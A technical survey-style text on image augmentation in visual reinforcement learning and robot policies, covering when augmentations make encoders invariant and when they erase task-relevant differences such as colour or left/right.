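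Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, describe such chains with an *augmentation graph*. Each image is a point, and a line joins two images if they can be altered to produce the same image. An encoder that gives identical vectors to every positive pair must give the same vector to all images in a connected part of the graph. If the vectors in a pair can differ by up to ε, these differences can add up along the chain. A and D are three lines apart, and each line involves two pairs, so their vectors can differ by at most 6ε.

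In a study of photograph classification, Zhang and colleagues use chains to explain how contrastive learning groups photographs of the same class without using labels. Two cars may look different as a whole, but close crops of their tyres look much the same, and this overlap links the two photographs. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022), an earlier paper on the same theory, examined this process on artificial data. With no augmentation, none of the examples were linked. At an augmentation strength of 0.1, the examples in each class formed one connected group with no links to other classes, and a classifier reached 100 percent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues warn that even stronger augmentation can make different classes overlap.

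In reinforcement learning, no labels mark where a group should end, and value may change gradually along a chain. Suppose moving a scene one pixel to the right lowers its value by 0.1. Treating shifts of up to four pixels as equal in value then creates an error of at most 0.4, which a designer might accept. But if DrQ's equation held exactly for every image in a chain 40 pixels long, the two ends would have equal values, although their true values differ by 4.

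In such a case the critic's loss can't reach zero, and the outcome depends on the method. Suppose a flexible critic is trained with RAD or DrQ on images from every position, with fixed targets. An image that shows the scene at column 50 may have come from any column between 46 and 54, so the critic learns the average of those nine targets. Some loss remains because the targets differ, but the value falls steadily, so their average equals the correct value for column 50 and the critic still learns the slope. An explicit penalty with a large enough weight could outweigh the targets and flatten the slope along the whole chain.

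### What a shift keeps and what it loses

Suppose a robot's hand appears at column 30 of the picture and its target at column 50. Shifting the picture four pixels to the right moves them to columns 34 and 54. The gap is still 20 pixels, so an encoder that ignores shifts can represent how far the hand has to go and in which direction. It can also represent the arm's posture, the colours of objects and, because every frame in a stack shifts together, their motion. It can't represent which columns the hand and target occupy.

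This loss is often harmless because the scenery gives the encoder a fixed reference. If the hand moves eight pixels to the right above a stationary table, its distance from the table's edge changes, so the new picture isn't a shifted copy of the old one. The encoder can use that distance to locate the hand. In such a scene, ignoring shifts mainly means ignoring small errors in where the camera points.

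Ignoring shifts can discard information the agent needs when the image has no scenery. If a white dot moves across a plain black background, every movement of the dot is a shift of the whole picture. An encoder that ignores shifts completely would produce the same output wherever the dot was, so an agent relying on it couldn't carry out the task of bringing the dot to the centre of the frame.

Real pictures have borders, which complicate the ideal case. DrQ fills the gap left by a shift with repeated border pixels, which leave a smear on the side the picture moved away from. A network that detects the smear can infer the shift and undo it. A shift can also push an object out of the frame, which destroys information and violates an assumption of the chain argument.

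### The content and style theorem

Overlapping views explain why some images merge, but not what an encoder retains about the rest. For contrastive learning, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a theorem that covers both. They treat an image as the product of hidden factors, such as an object's position, its colour and the lighting, which a rendering process turns into pixels. *Content* consists of the factors that the augmentations leave alone, and *style* of the factors that they vary. The theorem makes four assumptions:

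- The two views in a positive pair always have the same content.
- Rendering is smooth and reversible, so an image determines all the factors behind it.
- The factors vary continuously, and practically every combination of them can occur.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing between the views, and when it changes, it can take any value in some neighbourhood of its old one.

Let g be a smooth encoder that outputs as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content factors. Suppose that it minimizes

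L = mean of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are two views of an image. H is the entropy of the latent vectors, which is highest when they fill the latent space evenly. The theorem then states that

g(x) = h(c)

for some invertible function h of the content c. The latent vector contains everything about the content and nothing else about the image.

The proof first constructs an encoder that depends only on the content and spreads it evenly over the latent space. This encoder makes the distance between views zero and the entropy as high as possible, so any other encoder that minimizes the loss must do both. If such an encoder responded to a style factor anywhere, small changes in that factor would move the latent vector. Those changes occur with positive probability, so the average distance between views would be above zero. The encoder must therefore depend on content alone. Von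 Kügelgen and colleagues then use an earlier result to show that an encoder that fills the space evenly can't map two different contents to the same vector.

The fourth assumption requires only small changes in style. An augmentation doesn't have to turn red into blue in one step if it can do so through many slightly different colours, just as shifts of four pixels can merge pictures 24 pixels apart.

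With very many negative examples, the InfoNCE loss used in CURL approximates L, because pushing different images apart spreads them over the latent space. CURL still fits the theorem only loosely, because its latent vector has 50 numbers however many content factors there are, and the critic's loss also trains the encoder. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder with more outputs than content factors used the spare ones for style, which raised the entropy, while one with too few kept a mixture of the content. SODA and RAIR have no entropy term, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

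Augmentations also break the theorem's assumptions in practice. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that altering an image tends to change several factors together, and that colour distortion can produce combinations of colours that the rendering process never would. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfectly minimized loss.

Even when an encoder drops style, its output may still predict style if style depends on content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content factors and five style factors and measured how well the latent vector predicted each group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When style was independent of content, the scores were 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When style partly depended on content, they were 0.99 and 0.80. Similarly, if every dangerous object in the training data is both red and round, an agent that ignores colour can still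 avoid them by their shape, but this fails when it meets red objects of other shapes.

In the theorem, content is whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not the agent needs it for its task. Von Kügelgen and colleagues draw this conclusion and advise particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) write in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* that "one task's style may be another's content". For example, ignoring colour and orientation can help a system recognise everyday objects but can hurt one that has to tell similar species apart.

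### Which states coincide, but not how far apart the others are

In the ideal case, then, the augmentations determine which images share a latent vector. Two images share one exactly when they have the same content. The distances between different vectors depend on the function h, and the theorem establishes only that h is invertible.

Suppose the content consists of two factors and the encoder maps them evenly onto a square. A second encoder could do the same and then twist the points inside a circle within the square, rotating those near the centre by half a turn and those near the rim hardly at all. The twist preserves area, so the latent vectors still fill the square evenly, and views of the same image still coincide. The two encoders therefore have exactly the same loss, but the distances between their latent vectors can differ. Two points on the same ray from the centre, at distances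 of 0.1 and 0.4 from it, start 0.3 apart. If the twist rotates the inner point by half a turn and leaves the outer one in place, they end up 0.5 apart.

With a single content factor, the latent space cannot be twisted, so filling it evenly determines the encoder except for its direction. Distances in the latent space then reflect how common each state is in the data. Suppose the factor is the gap between a hand and its target, from 0 to 20 centimetres. If half of the training images show gaps under 2 centimetres, those gaps take up half of the latent space. If only 5 percent do, they take up 5 percent of it, even though the task is the same.

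The same problem arises in generative models, which learn to produce data from latent vectors. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) points out that smooth, invertible deformations can change such a model's latent space almost arbitrarily without affecting how well the model fits the data. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained a model repeatedly on measurements of gene activity in cells. The clusters looked similar across runs, but the distances between them changed considerably.

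Syrota and colleagues mention a distance that no invertible deformation can change, which is 0 if two latent vectors are equal and 1 if they are not. They dismiss it as revealing little and instead propose measuring the length of a path between two latent vectors after the model has turned the path into data. This requires a *decoder*, a network that produces data from latent vectors. RAD, DrQ and CURL don't have one.

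Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example for contrastive learning. Suppose all views of each training image map to the same point, but these points are scattered at random over the latent space. With many images, the contrastive loss is as low as it can be, yet a classifier based on each class's average position does hardly better than chance. The loss allows this when different images of the same class have no augmented views in common. The network's design and the other losses also shape the latent space, and they often give it a sensible layout. But the augmentations don't guarantee one, which matters if a designer computes rewards from latent distances.

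### Red keys and blue keys

A small example shows how much reward an agent can lose when an augmentation merges the wrong states. The agent meets one key at a time and can pick it up or skip it. Seventy percent of the keys are red, and picking one up gives a reward of 1. The other 30 percent are blue and give a reward of -1. Skipping a key gives 0.

An agent that sees colour picks up the red keys and skips the blue ones, earning 0.7 points per key on average. Suppose training includes random recolouring, and the encoder gives red and blue keys the same latent vector. The agent then has to treat all keys alike. Picking up every key earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, which is better than skipping them all. Merging the two colours therefore lowers the average score by 0.3 points per key, and further training cannot recover this loss while the encoder stays unchanged.

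The loss from the merger depends on how common the blue keys are and how many points each one takes away. If they make up 1 percent of the keys, the merger lowers the score by only 0.01 points per key, which a designer could easily miss in a test score. If blue keys are 30 percent again but each one takes away 10 points, picking up everything would lose 2.3 points per key on average, so the best remaining policy is to skip every key. The agent then misses the full 0.7 points per key that it could have earned by seeing colour. The agent also depends on the mix of keys staying the same. If it learned to pick up everything in the original game and then entered a building where 70 percent of the keys were blue, it would lose 0.4 points per key, while an agent that saw colour would gain 0.3.

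Some colour augmentations would leave a red key and a blue key distinguishable. Grayscale conversion turns a bright red key and a dark blue key into different shades of grey, which the encoder can still tell apart. Slight changes of hue would also keep the keys separate if the game had no others, but if it had keys in every shade of purple, the same changes could link red to blue through a chain of overlapping views.

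The critic's loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the augmentation has hidden the cause of the reward or there was no visible cause to find. When recolouring hides the keys' colour from the critic, its best estimate of the value of picking up a key is 0.4, and its average squared error is 0.84. The error would be the same in a game where colour meant nothing and each key added or subtracted a point at random, with the same odds. Training a second critic without recolouring would distinguish the two cases, because its error would fall to zero in the first game and stay at 0.84 in the second.

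## Does training with augmentations really make the encoder invariant?

Ideally, an encoder trained with random shifts gives every shifted copy of an image the same latent vector. A real network only approximates this, and a high score doesn't measure how closely. Augmentation might raise the score by making the agent ignore position, but it might also work in some other way, in which case the designer has less control over what the agent ignores than the theory implies.

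Laskin and colleagues found some early evidence for invariance. They drew *attention maps*, which shade the parts of a picture an agent relies on most, for agents that had learned to make a simulated robot walk. With random cropping, the shading was concentrated on the robot's body. With other augmentations, or with none, more of it fell on irrelevant parts of the scene.

This is weak evidence of invariance. A crop moves the robot and the floor together, so it encourages the encoder to ignore the picture's position in the frame, not the floor. An encoder could respond only to the robot's body and still produce a different latent vector for each horizontal position of the body. A test for invariance would encode several augmented copies of one picture and compare the results, but a map of a single picture doesn't do this. The agent trained with crops was also by far the best walker in the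 group, so its tidier map may only reflect that it had learned the task.

Slightly better evidence comes from splitting the crop into a translation, which moves the picture, and a window, which hides its border. Laskin and colleagues found that translation and cropping, each used alone, improved the final score more than any other augmentation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from moving the picture rather than hiding its border. They infer that cropping works by adding invariance to position, but the comparison doesn't show why moving the picture helps.

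### A critic that fits its own noise

Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, give a different reason. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the camera keeps a fixed position relative to the robot, so tolerating shifts should help the agent little. They trained DrQ-v2 on the running cheetah and switched the shifts off halfway through training, after 500,000 steps. This agent finished slightly ahead of one that kept the shifts throughout, while an agent trained without shifts made no consistent progress. Switching them off at 200,000 steps also led to nearly the usual final score, so the shifts seem to matter mainly at the start.

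The critic's targets, r + γQ′(s′, a′), are worst at the start of training, because most rewards are close to zero and Q′ comes from a network with nearly random weights. If r is 0, Q′ is 0.3 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.297, regardless of the state's true value. A flexible convolutional encoder can find tiny pixel patterns that distinguish one record from another, and the critic can use them to fit these arbitrary targets. Because Q′ is a delayed copy of the critic, the noise then reappears in later targets. Cetin and colleagues call this *catastrophic self-overfitting*.

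To isolate it, they collected 15,000 records from a cheetah that moved at random, trained a critic on them until it stopped improving, and then trained an actor against the finished critic. The best attempt in the data scored 10.8. The table shows how the actor did after different kinds of critic training.

| What the critic learned from | Final critic loss | Actor's return |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted pictures | 0.021 | 86.5 ± 11.3 |
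| Unshifted pictures | 0.0021 | 9.2 ± 12.1 |
| Joint positions and velocities, no pictures | 0.012 | 79.1 ± 7.7 |
| Unshifted pictures, encoder frozen at random weights | 0.023 | 43.6 ± 20.2 |
| Unshifted pictures, encoder frozen after training with shifts | 0.012 | 77.6 ± 18.5 |

The critic without shifts reached a tenth of the loss and produced a useless actor. Its estimates matched its own targets almost perfectly from the beginning, but matched the returns that actually followed much less well than those of the critic with shifts. The row with random weights is the hardest to square with an explanation based on invariance. That encoder had never been trained on a shifted picture, and the actor still did several times better than with an encoder that was free to learn. (The last row fits either explanation, since an encoder trained with shifts may have become invariant to them.)

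The proposed cure, shifting the picture by a few pixels, works through the *gradients*, the corrections that training sends back through the network. A convolutional layer produces grids of numbers called feature maps, computing each number in a map by applying the same filter to a different patch of the picture. Without augmentation, the gradients for neighbouring positions pointed in unrelated directions, and the same jagged pattern persisted from batch to batch. A shift moves the patch that fed one position to a neighbouring one. Over many updates the gradients of neighbours blend, so the jagged part cancels and the consistent part remains. In the offline experiment, the encoder trained without shifts was on average 2.85 times as sensitive to small pixel changes as the one trained with them.

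If the benefit comes from the smoothing, it should appear even without shifted images. Cetin and colleagues built a layer called A-LIX that does not alter the images. Instead, it randomly mixes each number in a feature map with its neighbours, over a range that shrinks as the targets become more informative. The method does not require the encoder to ignore position. It averaged 720 points on twelve tasks of medium difficulty, against 671 for DrQ-v2 with shifts, and 592 against 478 on three humanoid tasks.

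Smoothing probably doesn't fully explain why random shifts help. When Cetin and colleagues blurred the gradients with a fixed filter, the agent did better than one trained without augmentation but worse than one trained with ordinary shifts. They think the blur removed too much information. Random shifts also beat the mixing layer in the Atari game *Crazy Climber*, where the team suspects that tolerance of shifts helps. The team didn't compare the latent vectors of shifted copies, so they can't rule out that their encoders became invariant as a side effect. Still, their results show that an agent's higher score with random shifts is not evidence that its encoder ignores position.

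### The augmentations that help most change little

Another result points the same way. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Better with Less*, asked which properties of an augmentation make agents learn faster. They define its *hardness* by taking a policy trained without augmentation and testing it on ordinary and on altered pictures:

hardness = return on ordinary pictures / return on altered pictures

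A policy that scores 800 on ordinary pictures and 400 on altered ones gives a hardness of 2. In the Control Suite, agents' scores fell steeply as hardness rose, and beyond some point augmentation did more harm than good. At the same hardness, an augmentation helped more if it had more *spatial diversity*, for example by moving the picture in more directions. Varying an augmentation's strength helped only when the variation was moderate. Combining two kinds of augmentation never beat using the better one alone, whether Ma, Zhang and colleagues applied them in succession, blended the results or picked one at random each time.

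A hardness near 1 means that a policy trained without the augmentation already copes with the altered pictures. Such a policy has little invariant behaviour left to learn, yet these augmentations speed up learning the most. This fits better with the benefit coming from many small random movements that smooth the gradients than with it coming from learned invariance. However, the finding is about learning speed in the training environment, where tolerating unfamiliar pictures brings no extra reward. The overlays in SVEA are strong alterations, and they helped when Hansen and colleagues tested agents against video backgrounds.

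### Digits that survive their own removal

The objections so far concern the critic's loss. The case for invariance should be stronger for a contrastive loss such as CURL's, which compares altered copies directly. However, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that common practice in image recognition doesn't fit the idea that augmentations teach invariance.

Researchers routinely shift hues and brightness when they train general-purpose encoders, although colour helps to identify birds and brightness helps to tell the time of day. Repeated brightness changes can turn any photograph completely black or completely white, so the chain of overlapping copies described in the theory would eventually link all photographs. An encoder that fully ignored brightness changes would therefore have to give every photograph the same latent vector, and could not tell them apart.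 Researchers could make an encoder ignore colour by converting every picture to grayscale, but they mostly avoid this because they want to keep the colour.

Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentations act as *feature dropout*, sometimes removing a feature so that the encoder can't rely on it alone and must learn others too. They tested this with a *viewmaker*, a network that learns to alter pictures to make the contrastive task as hard as possible within a limit on the total change. They pasted four copies of a handwritten digit over small photographs of objects, and the viewmaker learned to scribble over the digits, often making them unreadable.

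The encoder trained with the viewmaker kept information about the digits, which it should have lost if it ignored whatever the augmentation varies. A simple classifier using the encoder's output on unaltered pictures identified the digit correctly 94.3 percent of the time, against 86.7 percent with standard augmentations designed by experts, and the object 69.3 percent of the time, against 58.8 percent. With letters in place of digits, the viewmaker did better on the letters and slightly worse on the objects. In recordings of spoken digits over background noise, accuracy on the digits was 60.8 percent with the viewmaker's encoder, but only 10.1 percent, which is chance level, with an encoder trained with one standard set of augmentations.

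The contrastive loss explains why the encoder keeps the digits, since anything the two copies usually share helps it match them. If the digit is legible in both copies of most pairs, recognising it rules out about nine in ten of the wrong candidates for those pairs. Under the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the digit would count as style and the encoder would drop it, but the theorem doesn't cover encoders with more outputs than the content needs, and real encoders usually have more.

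None of these experiments involved an agent, but they are still relevant to designing one. RAD's grayscale augmentation removes the colour from only some pictures. If feature dropout is the right account, the resulting encoder can work without colour but still encodes it when it is present. Converting every picture to grayscale, both in training and in use, is a more reliable way to ensure that an agent never acts on colour.

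### Comparing the copies

Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured invariance directly, which the attention maps do not do. They gave trained encoders two altered copies of the same picture and computed the cosine similarity of the outputs. Each agent learned to walk using SVEA with a different strong augmentation, and the measurements were taken 100,000 steps into training.

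| Augmentation | Similarity in the critic's encoder | Similarity in the actor's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Overlay with a photograph | 0.939 | 0.906 |
| Random convolution | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Rotation | 0.660 | 0.536 |

Ordinary random shifts, which SVEA also always applies, gave similarities between 0.91 and 0.96. A similarity of 0.906 corresponds to an angle of about 25 degrees, and 0.536 to about 58 degrees, so for every augmentation except blur, the copies are far from identical. Blur may make the encoder look more invariant than it is, because it changes a small picture so little.

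These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different postures of the robot are. A similarity of 0.906 between two copies of one posture indicates a good deal of invariance if different postures typically have a similarity of 0.2, but almost none if they also have a similarity of 0.9.

The differences between the rows are more informative. Agents with the same training and the same kind of loss ended up with very different degrees of invariance, depending on how hard the alteration was to undo. There are only 81 random shifts, while random convolution can recolour a picture in infinitely many ways. Hu and colleagues found that making four updates per step instead of one helped when the critic's targets used random convolution or rotation. They also revise the diagnosis by Hansen and colleagues, who blamed strong augmentations for making the targets fluctuate. With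 random convolution, the targets' variance was only moderately larger (1.31 against 0.80, for targets averaging around 200), but their mean squared error against the returns that followed was about twice as large (55 against 29). On this reading, the critic had not yet learned to ignore the recolouring.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when implicit regularization makes a policy invariant. SAC trains its actor towards a policy that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets how varied the actions should be. Suppose α is 1 and the critic assigns left a value of 1 and right a value of 0 in the original picture, but assigns both 0 in a shifted copy. The actor then learns to go left with probability 0.73 in the original and 0.5 in the copy, and its loss doesn't penalize the difference. If the critic gave the copy the same values as the original, both targets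 would be 0.73. Training on altered pictures therefore pushes the policy towards invariance only to the extent that the critic is already invariant.

For the critic, explicit and implicit regularization can be equivalent. Hu and colleagues prove that adding a penalty that compares the critic's estimate for an altered picture with the target y is the same as training on altered pictures with a larger share of unaltered ones mixed in. With a weight of 1 on the penalty, half of the pictures are unaltered, which gives SVEA's loss. In their experiments, the explicit terms that made a visible difference were the ones on the policy.

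Hu and colleagues measured this on the running version of the walker task, using the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for two randomly shifted copies of an image. The divergence was 0.266 for RAD and 0.293 for DrQ, so averaging over more views steadied the targets but didn't make the policy more consistent. Adding a penalty on the divergence reduced it to 0.099. For two bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to moving the centres from about 0.73 standard deviations apart (RAD) to about 0.44. They also added *tangent propagation*, a 1991 term that penalizes how fast the critic's output changes as the alteration grows stronger, but it had little further effect on these figures. With overlays instead of shifts, their full method reduced SVEA's divergence from 0.404 to 0.205. The walker's score against distracting videos rose from 450 to 508, but the spreads between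 runs were 60 and 80, so the gain on that task is uncertain.

### How many altered copies would be enough?

An encoder that falls short of invariance might just need more altered copies. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, answer the question exactly for a simpler kind of learner, one that fits a function as a weighted sum of r fixed building blocks. They take the alterations to form a *group*, which means that they can be combined and undone without leaving the set. Sliding a picture sideways so that whatever leaves on the right re-enters on the left is an example. Let r_inv be the number of dimensions that remain once only invariant functions count, n the number of examples, and m the number of randomly chosen alterations applied to every example. Up to constant factors, the expected squared error is

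r_inv/n + r/(nm)

Suppose r is 1,000 and r_inv is 100. Without augmentation the error is about 1,000/n. Ten alterations reduce it to 200/n, a hundred to 110/n, and the entire group to 100/n. After about r/r_inv alterations, here ten, adding more can at most halve the error, however large the group is. Using one fixed set of alterations for every function the learner might have to fit adds only a logarithmic factor.

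Exact invariance requires averaging over far more alterations than good accuracy does. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the group is finite and the building blocks are rich enough to express all its patterns, averaging over anything less than the whole group leaves some dependence on the alterations. A learner can therefore gain nearly all the accuracy that augmentation offers while its output still changes under the alterations.

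The exact thresholds don't apply to RAD or DrQ. A convolutional network isn't a fixed sum of building blocks, and DrQ's shifts don't form a group, because two four-pixel shifts can add up to eight pixels, which is outside DrQ's range. DrQ also draws new shifts each time it uses a record, so over a long run it can show the network all 81 possible shifts. Even then, the network would be exactly invariant only if training reduced the disagreement between shifted copies to zero, and measurements by Hu and colleagues suggest that it doesn't.

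### The same scene under a different light

*PICA-WAM* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, October 2026), a study of robot arms, includes the missing baseline, which is how far apart two different states are. It studies *world action models*, which start from a network pretrained to generate video and learn to predict both the coming frames and the robot's movements. They learn from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. The network's video stream processes the pictures, and its action stream reads from the video stream at every layer and produces the movements.

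Zou and colleagues trained one such model in three versions with the same data and schedule. The baseline saw ordinary clips. The augmented version saw clips with random changes of brightness, colour and noise, sometimes with a slight crop and rotation, and often with blur or fog. The aligned version saw the same altered clips and had one further loss:

L = −(1/K) Σₖ cos(g(hₖ⁽⁸⁾(x̃)), hₖ⁽²⁰⁾(x))

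Here x is the original clip and x̃ the altered one. The action stream represents a planned movement as K vectors, and hₖ⁽⁸⁾ is the k-th of them at layer 8. The target hₖ⁽²⁰⁾ comes from layer 20 of a slowly changing copy of the model, which is given the original clip and gets no gradient from the loss. A small network g translates between the two layers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two vectors in every pair point in the same direction, so the altered clip has to lead to the same plan as the original. This resembles SODA's setup, except that the target comes from a deeper layer and the copy gets a less noisy version of the frames the model is learning to predict. Zou and colleagues add the loss with a weight of 0.05 and discard the copy and g after training.

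For the test, they replayed demonstrations in a simulator, stopped at chosen moments, and rendered exactly the same state twice, once normally and once with an altered appearance. Each pair shows one arrangement of arm and objects, so any difference in the network's response comes from appearance alone. They then computed

sensitivity = distance between the two renderings / distance between two different states

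with both distances taken between the network's internal vectors. The two different states come from the same attempt, at least eight control steps apart. A sensitivity of 1 means that a change of appearance moves the vectors as far as a real change in the scene does.

The table gives the results at layer 8. *Drift* is the distance, after 32 steps, between the robot hand's positions under the plans made from the two renderings. The "seen" changes are kinds of blur and fog also used in training. The "unseen" changes are glass blur and new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

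| Measure | Changes | Baseline | Augmented | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video sensitivity | Seen | 0.610 | 0.530 | 0.369 |
| Video sensitivity | Unseen | 0.755 | 0.655 | 0.455 |
| Action sensitivity | Seen | 0.407 | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Action sensitivity | Unseen | 0.486 | 0.189 | 0.075 |
| Drift (mm) | Seen | 16.14 | 9.41 | 5.49 |
| Drift (mm) | Unseen | 16.42 | 11.24 | 6.21 |

On unseen changes, augmentation alone cut the action stream's sensitivity by 61 percent but the video stream's by only 13 percent. Adding the alignment loss increased these reductions to 85 and 40 percent, even though the loss applies only to the action stream.

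Two features of the study make the contrast look sharper than it would be for an agent like DrQ's. First, the video stream has to predict the altered frames, so it has to keep track of their lighting and colour, which DrQ's loss doesn't require. Second, layer 8 is the layer that the alignment loss trains, so the aligned model's action figures there were bound to be good. The drift doesn't have the second problem, because it depends on the finished movements. It fell by 32 percent with augmentation and 62 percent with alignment.

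Measuring only one layer can also miss changes in later layers. With augmentation alone, the video stream became less sensitive than the baseline in its middle layers but more sensitive in layers 21 to 25. To test whether this affects the robot's actions, Zou and colleagues took the network's response to a normal rendering, replaced the video vectors in those layers with the ones from the altered rendering, and recomputed the action. The swap changed the action 84 percent as much in the augmented model as in the baseline, and 35 percent as much in the aligned model.

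### Pressure on the output, pressure on the vectors

Implicit regularization gives a designer real but loose control over invariance. It mainly constrains the output that the loss scores, such as an estimated value or a movement, and only weakly constrains the latent vectors from which the network computes that output. Training on recoloured pictures should make the agent's actions depend less on colour, but recoloured copies of a picture won't necessarily share a latent vector. The degree of invariance depends on how difficult the alteration is and how long training lasts. An explicit loss on the vectors gives tighter control near the layer where it is applied, but invariance is still a matter of degree. In the aligned model, an unfamiliar change of appearance moved the video vectors nearly half as far as a real change in the scene.

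Loose control over what the encoder ignores may be enough for the task itself. On simulated tasks with altered scenes, the baseline succeeded 69.6 percent of the time, the augmented model 79.0 percent and the aligned model 83.1 percent, so augmentation alone brought most of the improvement. Part of the remaining gain was unrelated to appearance, since the augmented model reached 81.3 percent when Zou and colleagues added a similar alignment loss in which the copy read the same altered clip. That leaves 1.8 points for the comparison between appearances.

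Augmentation also gives imprecise control over what the network ignores. None of the training alterations replaced the background, yet augmentation raised success with new backgrounds from 60.6 to 74.2 percent. Success with rearranged objects fell from 81.4 to 78.3 percent, although none of the alterations moved the objects. The chosen augmentations determine which differences training pushes the network to ignore, but the network may still respond to some of them and may also change how it treats other differences.

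## When does an augmentation remove a difference the task needs?

In the example of the red and blue keys, recolouring lowers the agent's score because whether a key is worth picking up depends on its colour. A difference that changes the reward or the best action is a *task-relevant difference*, and an encoder that gives both keys the same latent vector has *excessive invariance*. Real tasks seldom have such a simple rule. Researchers usually see only that an agent scores lower with some augmentation, and then have to work out whether the agent lost information it needed or just had more trouble learning.

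### One augmentation, several games

Laskin and colleagues ran RAD with PPO on three Procgen games. The agents trained for 20 million steps on 100 or 200 levels and were scored on levels they had never seen. In BigFish, the player is a fish that grows by eating smaller fish. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Augmentation | BigFish, 100 levels | BigFish, 200 levels | StarPilot, 100 levels | StarPilot, 200 levels |
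|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| Crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 |
| Cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
| Cutout-color | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| Rotate | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 |
| Grayscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| Color jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 |

Cropping raised the agent's score in every column, while random convolution always lowered it. On BigFish with 200 levels, color jitter and random convolution cut the score by about two thirds or more. On the third game, Jumper, no augmentation made a clear difference. Laskin and colleagues think new levels of Jumper are hard because of their layout, which these augmentations don't address.

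In another test, the same team trained agents on 500 levels of a modified version of the game CoinRun, using half of its visual themes, and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. A theme sets the look of the background, floor, player and obstacles. Three augmentations that change colour (random convolution, color jitter and cutout-color) each led to better performance on the new themes than cropping did.

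As Laskin and colleagues describe the rules of BigFish, size decides which fish the player can eat, and colour plays no part. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless left BigFish out of their recolouring experiments because they think the colours of objects carry meaning in it and three other games. So researchers can disagree about whether a difference matters to the task even in a simple video game.

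The StarPilot results are another reason to doubt that a lower score always means an augmentation removed information the game requires. With 100 levels, grayscale lowered the score from 18.0 to 10.6, but with 200 levels it made no difference. If grayscale had removed required information, more levels should not have made up for it. Random convolution stayed far behind with 200 levels, perhaps because it removed required information, because it made learning hard, or because of the faulty probability ratio that RAD introduces into PPO.

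### The red ball and the blue ball

The clearest case of lost colour information comes from *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, in which Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, according to a written instruction. They used SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model that produces movements from camera images and an instruction. They trained it on 240 demonstrations and tested each version of the model in 80 attempts.

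Without augmentation, the arm succeeded 78.8 percent of the time. To prepare the model for changes of lighting, the team varied the saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images, and rotated their hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which can turn any colour into any other. Success fell to 48.8 percent at best, close to the 50 percent expected from an arm that always grasped one of the balls but ignored their colour.

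When the team kept the hue fixed and varied everything else over the same ranges, success rose to 95.0 percent. Only the hue rotation differed, so strong augmentation in general didn't cause the failure. Another sign that the model had stopped using colour is that it still succeeded in up to 90.5 percent of attempts when Watanabe and colleagues gave it grayscale images.

This problem would have been hard to spot in ordinary tests. The model with hue rotation scored within two points of the model without augmentation on two of three sets of simulated tasks, and eight points worse on the third. Most of these tasks can evidently be done without telling colours apart.

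The version that succeeded was also trained on some images with almost no colour, because its saturation factor ranged from 0 (grayscale) to 4. This is milder than scrambling the colour in every image, because the ball's colour still matches the instruction whenever it is visible. Hue rotation pairs the word "red" with balls of every colour, so a ball's colour alone no longer predicts whether the arm should take it.

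The rotated images still contain the answer. Each rotation shifts every hue in the image by the same amount, so the two balls stay the same distance apart on the colour wheel. A network could in principle learn to compare them, but it didn't learn to do so in training. An augmentation can therefore make an agent ignore a difference that is still present in the altered images, if the remaining evidence is harder to use than the cue the augmentation removed.

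Robots can also ignore colour words for reasons unrelated to augmentation. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) reports that policies built on π0.5, another vision-language-action model, responded in the same way to "pick up the red block" and "pick up the blue block". The paper suggests that the instruction may get lost among the visual data, since about 20 text tokens compete with about 512 image tokens. That cannot explain the difference between fixed and rotated hue in the experiment with the balls, because both versions were given the same instructions and used the same network.

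### Left, right and up

Flipping an image can make the word "left" in an instruction wrong, just as hue rotation can make "red" wrong. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that finds the part of an image an editing instruction refers to. Its training program flipped half of the images without changing the instructions, so about 2.9 percent of the training samples could have named the wrong side. Skipping the flip for those instructions improved agreement with human-drawn masks on both image datasets tested.

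There is little direct evidence of this kind of damage for robots, partly because designers prevent it. The two-armed robots in *GR-RL* (2025) and *Green-VLA* (2026) learn partly from mirrored images. In both projects, the designers also exchanged the images from the two wrist cameras and swapped "left" and "right" in the instructions, so "the hole on the left" became "the hole on the right".

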